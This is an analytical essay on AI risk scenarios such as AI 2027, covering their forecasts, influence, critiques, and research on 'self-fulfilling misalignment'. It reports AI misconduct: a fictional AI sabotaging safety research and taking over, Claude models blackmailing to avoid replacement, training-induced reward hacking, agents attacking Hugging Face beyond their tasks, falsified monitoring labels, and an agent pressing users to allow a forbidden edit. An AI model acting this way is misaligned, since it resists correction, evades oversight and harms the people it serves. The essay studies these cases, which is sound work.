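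The evidence that imagining a future in detail helps people find neglected questions is mostly anecdotal, but the risk of being misled is low, because anyone can judge a question on its merits, whether it came from a game, a novel or a meeting. Tversky and Kahneman, who were sceptical of scenarios as forecasts, accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible.

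The evidence is against using a vivid scenario to estimate a probability. People who need an estimate should make it for the outcome alone, before they read the story, and check that their figures for competing outcomes add up to 100%. Asking for a number of people instead of a percentage can also reduce errors. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, which is part of the first. Only 25% made this mistake when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. That fell to 11% among those who were also asked first to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55.

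A reader of an AI scenario could similarly imagine 100 ways the next ten years might go, then estimate in how many an AI system escapes its developer's control, and in how many it escapes in the way the story describes. Both numbers would be guesses, because possible futures can't be counted like men in a survey, but it would be an obvious mistake to make the second number larger than the first.

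## What have AI 2027 and later scenarios done?

AI 2027 reached a much larger audience than most writing about AI risk, and it made enough dated predictions that other people can check its accuracy. So far, AI has advanced somewhat more slowly than in the story. There is plenty of evidence that people noticed the scenario, but little that it changed policy and none about how well readers understood its argument.

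### How the authors wrote it

In August 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post describing how he expected AI to develop over the next five years. He wrote it before ChatGPT existed, when hardly anyone outside the field had talked to a language model. He foresaw models that reason in written steps, American limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander jokes that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then lists some mistakes. For example, Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022, and the AI propaganda he expected did not appear.

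Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, to write a sequel. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Alexander then rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Eli Lifland, a co-author, thinks the rewriting contributed a great deal to the scenario's success.

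The website also has supplements that forecast computing power, security, the goals AI systems might have, and how soon and how fast AI will improve. In Daniel Filan's 2026 interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the computing figures went almost directly into the plot. He says the forecast of when AI would automate programming came later, when moving the plot to 2028 would have meant a lot of rewriting, so it mainly explained the authors' reasoning. Readers could easily assume that a forecasting model had produced the date in the title.

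The authors wrote a disastrous ending first and then a more hopeful one. Lifland says they wanted to show what success might involve, and worried that a single ending would make them seem too confident. They also tried to write a good ending in which making AI safe takes longer than a few months, but couldn't think of believable politics that would allow so long a delay. Lifland considers that a useful discovery, and it does at least show what these authors find believable.

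### The plot

In the story, AI agents improve through 2025 and 2026 and speed up research at OpenBrain, a fictional American company. Early in 2027, when the agents can do nearly all of OpenBrain's programming, China steals its leading model. AI systems then develop better AI systems, and by the end of the year they far exceed people at every mental task. OpenBrain's staff find signs that one system, Agent-4, is misaligned and sabotaging safety research. Someone leaks their warnings to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to slow down with China only months behind. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on. Agent-4 builds a successor to serve its goals, the American and Chinese AIs arrange a sham peace deal, and robots build an economy that can run without people. In 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon.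 In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer design and its AI turns out to be aligned, which leaves a small group of executives and officials with enormous power.

AI 2027 includes many details that its authors think are unlikely. They had to give the AI a particular goal, for example, and Lifland recalls putting the chance of that goal at perhaps 10% or 20%. Readers are most likely to remember the AI killing everyone, but Lifland thinks a misaligned AI in control of the world would probably not do this, since keeping people alive would take few of its resources. Many of the other authors put the chance that such an AI would kill everyone at close to 50% when they wrote the story.

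### Why 2027, if the authors expected it later?

When the project began, Kokotajlo thought there was a 50% chance that AI would match top experts at nearly everything by 2027. By publication, his median date had moved to 2028, and his co-authors' medians were even later. They kept the story in 2027 because it was still the single most likely year in Kokotajlo's view and, as Alexander admits, because changing it would have been annoying.

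The most likely year can come well before the median. Suppose someone gives such an AI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 18% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but there is a 75% chance that the AI arrives after it. The median is 2029, when the running total passes 50%. Forecasts of new technology often have this shape, because a technology can arrive only a few years early but may arrive decades late.

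In a post about the first few weeks after publication, the AI Futures Project gives one reason for the difference. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each had a 30% chance of happening and delaying AI, a writer who always picked the more likely outcome would leave out all three. But if the three were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, so the story with no shocks would be only about 34% likely. In practice, a war over Taiwan would probably crash the markets too, so the chance of at least one shock would be somewhat lower.

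The example came from a reply to a reader called Yitzi, who had written a rival scenario in which all three shocks happen. On the same assumptions, the chance of all three happening is under 3%. There is a 63% chance that one or two happen, which neither scenario describes.

Lifland noticed the same problem while writing. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, an author who picks the most likely outcome for every month will never include it. But over the five years the story covers, the chance of no such event is only about 16%. Leaving out every unlikely event therefore makes a scenario unrepresentative, even though adding detail makes it less probable. Lifland thinks the scenario probably should have included more surprises, though critics could then have objected to each one.

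*AI 2027* did not explain its date clearly enough. Its website called the scenario a "best guess", while Alexander's announcement described it as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that only about a fifth of possible futures would go faster. A note about the likeliest year and the median was added to the website in November 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that the *Guardian* and other papers still compared the old likeliest year with a newer median, which made Kokotajlo's forecast seem to have moved by more than three years when his median had moved by about two and a half. It also acknowledges that the old medians had not been displayed very prominently.

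### How the predictions have held up

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the story. They thought most of the predictions without numbers were on pace.

The overall figure of 65% hides large differences between predictions. AI 2027 predicted that the best AI would score 85% on a software engineering test by mid-2025, up from 72%, but the best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. The 65% comes from averaging over categories, which gives a lower result than counting every prediction equally (a mean of 75% and a median of 84%).

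One grade for AI 2027's predictions depends on which forecast is used for comparison. METR measures the length of programming tasks AI can complete, in terms of the time a person would need. Progress on this measure was at 104% of the pace predicted by a typical path from the 2025 model behind AI 2027, but 66% of the pace predicted by the published curve, which contained a mistake.

Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, argued that the most important prediction was how much AI would speed up AI research, and that the authors had graded progress on this at only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that the figure was low mainly because they now thought they had overestimated the speed-up at the start. For example, a runner might be predicted to go from the 10-kilometre mark to the 16-kilometre mark in an hour, but actually start at 5 and finish at 11. She ran the predicted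 six kilometres, but got only one kilometre past her supposed starting point, which is 17% of the way. The reply is fair about the rate of progress, but the runner is still five kilometres behind, and in the story the level of the speed-up sets off the explosive progress of 2027.

In July the authors revised the overall figure to about 75%. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, then gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the measures included. By their own account, their biggest numerical error was about public concern. They expected more people to name AI in a survey, but the survey showed no change. They also wrote that China would merge its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened. Their estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind was roughly right.

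The authors chose the measures and did the grading themselves, but they published the individual results in a spreadsheet. A bigger limitation is that they have only been able to grade the ordinary part of the story. One reader of Second Thoughts described AI 2027 as two stories, one in which things carry on fairly normally until early 2027 and another in which AI suddenly takes over most office work. Accurate predictions about the first are weak evidence for the second, and weaker still for the claim that AI systems would then turn against people.

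Grading also gives Kokotajlo another way to forecast. If events keep following the story at 75% of its speed, AI will be able to replace a company's programmers by mid-2027. A dated scenario can help with forecasting even when its dates are wrong, as long as events roughly follow its order and the pace doesn't change much.

### How the authors changed their minds

The table shows the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought AI had a 50% chance of matching or beating top experts at virtually all mental tasks. The April 2026 figures are approximate because the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the change only as about a year and a half.

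| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In 2025 they moved their dates later, partly because of errors in their model. In early 2026 they moved them earlier again, mainly because AI was getting better at programming faster than they had expected. The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version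 of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by then.

In the update, every forecaster now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Their probabilities that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. The year in AI 2027's title is therefore close to their median again, nineteen months after publication.

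Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's report covers only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence much later usually doubt that this automation would soon lead to it, because they think AI would still need data and experience from other kinds of work, which better AI research can't quickly supply. Someone who held that view before the report has no reason to give it up now.

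*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares AI 2027 with OpenAI's and Google's figures on how their own staff use AI. The tasks that AI completes 80% of the time are more than 100 times as long in the scenario as inside either company. This doesn't contradict METR's estimate, because researchers can work much faster even with agents that need constant supervision. But the scenario requires agents that can soon work without supervision.

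Most other forecasters underestimated recent AI progress, while AI 2027 overestimated it. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, superforecasters, the public and AI experts all expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Dismissing AI 2027's predictions for this period as fantasy would therefore have been more misleading than accepting them.

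### A million visitors, a vice president and a Senate hearing

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks, and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss the scenario with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A later video version by AI in Context drew millions of views. Lifland had put the chance of a response this large at about 10%.

These numbers measure attention. A visitor may have read every footnote or left after a paragraph, and people already worried about AI were probably more likely to visit. Lifland, a co-author, believes that many readers came to take fast progress more seriously, and that people who enter AI safety through the scenario probably have a clearer picture of the danger than those who enter by other routes. Both claims are plausible, but they are his impressions, and no published trial has tested them.

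In May 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read AI 2027. Asked whether the United States might pause AI development if it became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China would carry on regardless. The interview is good evidence that the scenario reached a very senior official, but not that it changed his mind. In the story, fear of China is the main reason the committee ignores the warnings. Vance may already have held this view of China, but a reader could also get it from AI 2027, which makes the Chinese threat seem very real. Two months later the administration published its AI strategy under the title *Winning the Race*.

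The text of Kokotajlo's five-minute testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 does not mention AI 2027 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He relied mostly on a recent incident in which about a thousand AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face, knowing that this was outside their assigned tasks. He called for AI companies to be much more open and to spend perhaps 10% of their computing power on AI research instead of about half. The closest he came to telling a story was a comparison with *Jurassic Park*. He said METR, which had six days on site to investigate one incident, was like an inspector whom the park invites to look into one death but forbids to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs.

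The scenario made Kokotajlo better known, so it may have helped him get the invitation. But he was already known for his public break with OpenAI, and after the attack senators had an obvious reason to call expert witnesses. Separating these causes would require evidence from the senators or their staff. Nobody has identified a law or regulation that exists because of AI 2027.

### Is it advocacy, science fiction or a forecast?

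Some critics regard AI 2027 as an advocacy document. On its website, Kokotajlo and colleagues deny that it is a recommendation and say that their goal is "predictive accuracy". But Alexander hoped it would make a three-to-five-year timeline "feel plausible", and Lifland told Filan that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. Both aims are persuasive, and the second concerns what Freeman and colleagues called persuasion by format. A forecast can serve such an aim and still be honest. Kokotajlo and colleagues have repeatedly graded their predictions and changed their dates, which is some evidence that they care about accuracy.

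Others have called AI 2027 science fiction. Ali Farhadi, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told the *New York Times* that the forecast did not seem to be grounded in scientific evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that they set themselves "an impossible task", like predicting the course of a third world war, but point out that armed forces still find it worthwhile to game out a war over Taiwan. That comparison supports using scenarios to prepare for events rather than to predict them.

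Criticism of a scenario is more useful when it identifies the step that fails. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI risk, asked why Agent-4 does nothing when OpenBrain catches it and locks the memory that its copies share. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He had thought of it earlier but left the story unchanged because there were a few ways it could make sense. For example, Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, or the committee might act before Agent-4 finds out. He added that readers could take the objection as a reason to doubt the slowdown ending.

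Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, disputed the speed of the final stage of AI 2027. AI 2027 estimates that people would take about a hundred years to reach superintelligence without help from AI, but that AI would do it in about one. Newman replied that this requires every part of the research to speed up. If AI made nine-tenths of the work 250 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would be only about ten times faster. The AI Futures Project endorsed a reply by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that by this stage in the story AI is better than the best people at every research task, so no tasks remain for slower humans. The main disagreement is over whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would still hold research back, which Greenblatt accepted it might.

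The charge of false precision has the most support. Peter Johnson, a reader, found that the timelines model assumed such rapidly accelerating growth that its starting point hardly mattered. Even from an absurdly low starting ability, it predicted human-level AI within a few years. The model's developers answered that nobody should apply the trend to such a low starting point, but admitted that they had built this part quickly and should have made its influence clearer. A longer critique by the blogger titotal led to further corrections. Lifland thought titotal too dismissive of this sort of work but agreed with several of the technical points. In July 2025 Lifland's median forecast moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections.

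The authors had invited such challenges by offering bets to sceptics. They accepted an even $100 bet with Diego Basch, who thinks that AI will not reach their "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet $800 against their $100 that AI 2027 would turn out less accurate than "What 2026 Looks Like". At those odds, Kulveit needs a chance of winning above 89% to make money on average, while the authors need only 11%, so the bet is stronger evidence of Kulveit's confidence than of theirs.

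*AI 2027* also promised thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. This would have been a good response to the worry that one vivid future crowds out the rest, but Lifland was disappointed by the entries and thinks few people have built on the work. A more productive result was a joint article on where *AI 2027* agrees with *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay arguing that AI will change society slowly.

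### AI 2040 and testing policies

In July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues published the next big scenario, *AI 2040*, which has a different purpose. It sets out "Plan A", which they call a recommendation and "*not* a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Readers can't fairly grade the scenario by whether governments do this, but they can ask whether the plan would work if governments did.

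The plan was written as a story partly to test it. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals fail when their supporters try to describe a believable future in which the proposals help. The writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether each government or company would behave as the plan requires. For example, someone who proposes retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI has to say which jobs those workers will move to and why AI won't soon do those jobs too.

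The best example comes from their own draft, in which they wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI could replace programmers. While writing, they realised that neither country could check whether the other was keeping the agreement, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and gave such work a higher priority in their real recommendations. They had overlooked the problem until they had to put events in order, though an arms-control expert might have told them about it in a sentence.

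Passing this test is weak evidence for a policy, because the author also decides how everyone else behaves. The AI Futures Project agrees, and compares a scenario to the blueprint a building firm submits with its bid. A client should reject a firm that can't produce one, but shouldn't hire a firm just because it can. The project also warns that writing a detailed scenario can make authors overconfident and too attached to a single future, as the experiments on imagined events would suggest.

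Readers of AI 2040 soon found unstated assumptions. One commenter, Tóth Csaba, pointed out that the plan needs politicians to see AI and rivalry with China as one problem by 2028. He also asked why the American government never takes over the AI companies, which might be popular with voters. Another reader had already questioned whether governments would behave as the plan requires, since leaders sometimes act on pride or whim rather than in their country's interest. These comments support the claim that a concrete plan is easier to criticise, and show that its authors can't find all the weak points themselves. In a Lawfare podcast about the plan, Kokotajlo discussed why he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt it.

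### The Citrini scenario

The clearest sign of people acting on an AI scenario comes from the stock market. On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research and the investor Alap Shah published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which states at the start that it is a scenario and not a prediction. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment is above 10% and share prices have fallen 38% from their peak. The AI works as intended, so the scenario is not about misalignment. Companies replace office workers with AI, and the workers spend less. Falling sales then push companies to cut costs by buying more AI. Eventually people who had safe, well-paid jobs can't pay their mortgages.

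The next day the S&P 500 fell by about 1%. DoorDash and American Express, which the memo names as victims, each fell by more than 6%. Other news also affected prices. President Trump had just announced higher tariffs, and IBM lost about 13% after Anthropic advertised that its AI could modernise the old programming language on which much of IBM's business depends. But import tariffs don't explain why a food delivery company did so much worse than the market, so the memo probably caused part of the fall in the companies it named. The market recovered most of its loss on the Tuesday.

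This is better evidence of influence than a count of visitors, since people moved money within a day, but it is poor evidence that they believed the story. A trader who thought the memo was nonsense still had a good reason to sell if he expected others to take it seriously. The fall also doesn't show whether investors understood the argument or could name its weakest step, which is probably the assumption that governments and central banks would do little while demand collapsed. Within days, Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal pointing out that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% over the previous year. That was a reasonable objection to the idea that the crisis had already begun, but the memo placed most of the damage in 2027 and 2028.

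## What harm can these stories do, and what safeguards exist?

Critics say that stories about AI risk bypass readers' judgement, frighten people without giving them anything to do, and may even teach AI systems to misbehave. The first complaint is fair to some works but not others, and hardly anyone has studied the second. On the third, experiments show that texts about AI can change how an AI system behaves, but most of them tested conditions very different from publishing one more story.

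### Is it fair to persuade people by lowering their resistance?

Dahlstrom and Ho (2012), in *Ethical Considerations of Using Narrative to Communicate Science*, ask whether it is ethical to use a technique that works only if it stays hidden. People resist a story more once they notice that its author wants to persuade them. If the author only wants to explain something, readers can know this and still learn just as much. Dahlstrom and Ho therefore find it easy to justify stories that help people understand, but think stories that persuade need further defence.

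A writer who wants to persuade picks events that favour one side, follows a character who agrees with it or comes to agree with it, and hides or undermines the values on the other side. Stories meant to explain use events that show how something works, and a neutral character or several who disagree. Bostrom's fable of the sparrows leaves a good objection unanswered, so it is closer to explanation than *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, in which Alfonso loses every exchange.

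Dahlstrom and Ho accept that persuasion is sometimes right, and borrow a distinction from the political scientist Roger Pielke. When a tornado is coming, everybody wants to escape and only needs to know how, so persuading people to take shelter is easier to justify. In a dispute about abortion, people disagree about values, and no scientific finding can settle it. AI risk doesn't fit either case well. Nearly everyone would want to escape a catastrophe, but informed people disagree about whether one is coming, and a story that pushes readers to act as though it is treats that question as settled.

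Who tells the story also matters. People expect a press officer to promote an employer, but they expect scientists to be objective, so a scientist who persuades through a story is taking advantage of that trust. Readers probably expect similar objectivity from forecasters. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) quotes Lifland on how the AI 2027 team worked: "We took what we thought would happen and tried to make it engaging." That isn't underhand, but readers who trust the forecast may not notice how the engaging parts influence them. By contrast, the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the book's persuasive aim clear.

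One defence of stories is that all communication is selective, since even an essayist chooses which facts to include and which example to put first. Dahlstrom and Ho partly accept this defence, because all writing frames its subject somehow, but they point out that writers can choose whether to tell a story. They add that scientists who refuse to tell stories may be giving way to opponents who do.

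A better defence of vivid stories is that people neglect dangers they have never experienced. In 2014 the economist Justin Gallagher reported that Americans buy more flood insurance just after a flood and then gradually drop it. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so a vivid story may be the closest substitute for experience.

That would justify frightening people who underestimate the danger, but many readers may not underestimate it. Before reading anything, the Americans in the AI Impacts poll gave a much higher average estimate of the danger than the typical AI researcher does. A few very high answers can pull up an average, so the real gap may be smaller. Still, the public seems to neglect AI risk more because people rarely think about it than because they think it's impossible. A writer who wants to fix this would have to hold readers' attention without raising their estimates,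 which is hard to do with a story about extinction.

### Do frightening stories misdescribe AI?

A story can be accurate in every detail and still mislead. In Dahlstrom and Ho's example, someone refuses a vaccine and catches polio. This could happen, but most people who refuse the vaccine don't catch polio.

In 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences about GPT-4's attempt to get past a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out robots. In Harari's version, GPT-4 went to TaskRabbit, a site where people do odd jobs, and asked a worker to solve the puzzle. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), an essay by Amanda Gefter, calls this account "wildly misleading". The researchers who ran the test had pointed GPT-4 toward TaskRabbit and operated the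 website for it. Harari's story therefore exaggerates how much GPT-4 did on its own, but it is right that GPT-4 came up with the false excuse.

Researchers sometimes design an experiment partly to produce a story they can tell. In 2025 Anthropic placed AI models in an invented company where they could avoid replacement by blackmailing an engineer. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people". The result was genuine but is now out of date. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time, and no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in that test. Someone who remembers only the original story will be wrong about how current Claude models behave in that test.

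In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described four less theatrical cases, in which leading models from several companies sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. The essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up how did it happen* argues that such failures are not yet the kind that takeover scenarios need, because a model that fails at a task usually still does something related to it, such as obeying the letter of an instruction. The attack on Hugging Face that Kokotajlo described to senators is harder to explain this way, since the agents knew it was outside their tasks. These incidents show that AI systems deceive people outside fiction too, but they don't show that any system has a lasting goal of its own like those of the fictional Agent-4 and Sable.

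In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (*Prospect*, November 2026), the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else, and that the story flatters the people who tell it by implying that only a genius could build something so dangerous. Journalists then treat the builders as the best authorities. When Geoffrey Hinton told a BBC interviewer that a risk above 10% was "not unreasonable", she could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god."

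Ball is right that interviewers should ask where such a number comes from, because knowing how to build a system doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects. But Turing, Wiener and Good gave similar warnings decades before there was an AI industry to profit from them. Ball also says that the real counterargument is about framing, not probabilities. Framing can explain why people find the story easy to believe, but whether the story is true depends on what AI systems will do.

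### Fear with nothing to do

In 1965 Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students either a frightening or a milder pamphlet about tetanus. The frightening one made students keener on vaccination but no more likely to get it. Some students also received a campus map with the health centre marked and were asked to plan when they would go. About 28% of these students got the vaccine, compared with 3% of the others.

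The psychologist Kim Witte built a theory on results like this in 1992. People who hear about a serious danger try to reduce it if they think that something would help and that they could do it. Otherwise, they try to reduce their fear, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

Later reviews agree that frightening messages work better when they offer a feasible action, but disagree about how well they work without one. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers on such messages, mostly about health. On average, the messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations. The effect was 0.43 when the message also assured people that they could do something effective, and 0.21 when it didn't. Tannenbaum's team found no conditions under which fear reliably backfired. In 2013 Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues had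 reviewed a much smaller set of experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to deal with it. In those experiments, a greater threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to respond.

This is a difficulty for almost everything written about AI risk. Readers can't protect themselves from a misaligned superintelligence the way they can protect themselves from a disease by getting vaccinated. In AI 2027, a committee of executives and officials makes the decisive choice, and ordinary people have no part in it. Someone who believes the story could write to a legislator or change career, but may reasonably doubt that either would make much difference.

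All these studies measured persuasion, so they don't show whether frightened people become miserable or fatalistic. No study appears to have examined this among readers of AI scenarios. The nearest evidence is mixed. Jones and Paris found that dystopian fiction did not make people more apathetic, but the parents who read letters from 2050 thought the good future less likely afterwards.

After AI 2027 came out, a climate researcher commented that scenarios like it can harm people's mental health. The researcher suggested that a sample of experts, including people who expect slower progress, should have to vouch for such work before its authors publicise it.

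Kokotajlo replied that the first duty was to work out what the future might look like and say so clearly, while sparing readers distress where possible. Kokotajlo also doubted that approval from sceptics would help, because it would make the scenario harder to dismiss. That is a good answer to the original proposal, but if sceptics published their disagreements alongside the story, readers would learn that its dates are disputed, which might give some of them a sound reason to feel reassured.

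Kokotajlo hoped that the slowdown ending had helped, and asked for other ideas. The research on fear suggests telling readers what someone in their position could do and how much it might achieve. It may not achieve much, and a writer who exaggerates the effect to cheer people up misleads them in a different way.

### Could stories about dangerous AI make AI dangerous?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. They then train it to act as a helpful assistant and to solve problems. Many of the pretraining texts about AI, from *2001: A Space Odyssey* to research papers on deception, describe AI systems misbehaving. A model might learn from them that this is how AIs behave, and do the same when told that it is an AI. Alex Turner named this "self-fulfilling misalignment" in 2025.

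Hu, Wright and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran an early test in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means cheating to get a good score, for example by rigging the test that checks a program. The researchers trained Claude on invented documents that discussed its supposed tendency to cheat without showing how to do it, and Claude then cheated more. Training on documents that described Claude as honest about such things reduced cheating. The researchers asked readers to treat the work as preliminary.

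Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, went further by training small models from scratch. They trained each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and varied only the texts about AI. For one model they removed nearly all of these texts, including stories about characters such as HAL 9000. For two others they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems misbehaved (for one model) or resisted the temptation to misbehave (for the other). They then described situations to each model and asked it to choose between a safe action and a harmful one. In one situation, based on AI 2027, the model had to choose whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

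| What the model read about AI | Questions the added documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to situations the documents had not covered, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over. A model guessing between two options would pick the harmful one half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to guessing.

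The best evidence for the worry about existing writing comes from removing texts about AI from the training data. But the researchers removed news and technical articles along with fiction, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from stories. They also had the resources for only one training run per model, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

All four models then had the same further training to make them helpful and safe. When a prompt also told them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The model trained with extra bad examples also ended up behaving better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away once a model has a clear concept of it. However, some of their models that were given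 the bad examples only near the end of pretraining remained worse.

### What the developers found

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the blackmail to expectations about AI that Claude learned in pretraining, "most likely" from science fiction. The paper concludes that Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, so the model fell back on those expectations when it had to act on its own. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if it were playing somebody else. In an experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with new stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

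This shows that good stories can help, but not that science fiction caused the problem. The model could have learned blackmail from thrillers about people, or the scenario may have prompted it by including an embarrassing secret just when one was useful. To find out whether science fiction was responsible, Anthropic would have to train a model without it and run the same test. Training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas was also more efficient than training on stories, and reduced misbehaviour in similar tests to about 1%.

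OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging attempt with a larger model. In March 2026 its researchers trained two copies of a model similar to o4-mini, each on 230,000 documents from one of Tice and colleagues' two sets, then taught both to reason through mathematics and programming problems. The copy trained on good examples still did better on multiple-choice questions like the original ones. On tests that required carrying out tasks, the two copies did not differ from each other or from a third trained on neither set. Both behaved better than the third on some conversational tests, perhaps because reading any discussion of misbehaviour helps a model recognise it.

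These results are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's, since Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived further training. One likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic's further training rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's deliberately included no safety training. The documents also differed, as Anthropic's included descriptions of Claude's principles and character as well as stories, while OpenAI's were all about an AI choosing between a good action and a bad one.

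Stories can influence a model even if no AI appears in them. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the adviser is insulted and starts giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. After this training, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. Without those 100 stories, the rate after an insult was under 1%.

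The model picked up more from characters who resembled it. When helpful and dismissive characters had different odd habits, it mostly copied the habits of the helpful characters. If published fiction has the same effect, which nobody has tested, a story about a courteous assistant that quietly betrays its users might do more harm than *The Terminator*. But the model was trained on the experiment's stories last, with no safety training afterwards, whereas a published novel is mixed in with trillions of other words near the start of training.

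### Should people stop writing about it?

*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, by the AI Futures Project, which made AI 2027, responds to readers who told the project to keep quiet. It argues that later training shapes a model much more than the text it is first trained on. Claude seems to care more about animals than most people who write on the internet do, which suggests that its values come from Anthropic. The piece also describes a programming agent that kept trying to edit a file its users had told it to leave alone, and even tried to persuade them to make the edit. The agent had learned to finish tasks, so it could behave this way without copying a fictional villain. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, ordinary further training removed most of the cheating.

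The 2026 experiments support much of this, since the effect of the bad examples faded in OpenAI's tests and in one of Tice and colleagues' main comparisons. But Anthropic's account of the blackmail shows a gap in the argument, because later training can't correct behaviour in situations it doesn't cover, and developers will not think of every situation.

The reply is most convincing on quantity. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens, equivalent to nearly 140,000 scenarios of 30,000 words each, and the bad examples still had little effect. The AI Futures Project allows an exception for a story so accurate that a future AI recognises itself in it. In a loosely similar case, Anthropic reported in 2025 that an early version of Claude 4 sometimes mentioned an invented chicken company from one of Anthropic's own papers on deceptive AI.

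*Consider keeping your threat models private* proposes, as a compromise, that people hold back only dangers that are very new, far from obvious or especially catastrophic, and discuss the rest openly. The drawback is that these are also the dangers safety researchers most need to hear about.

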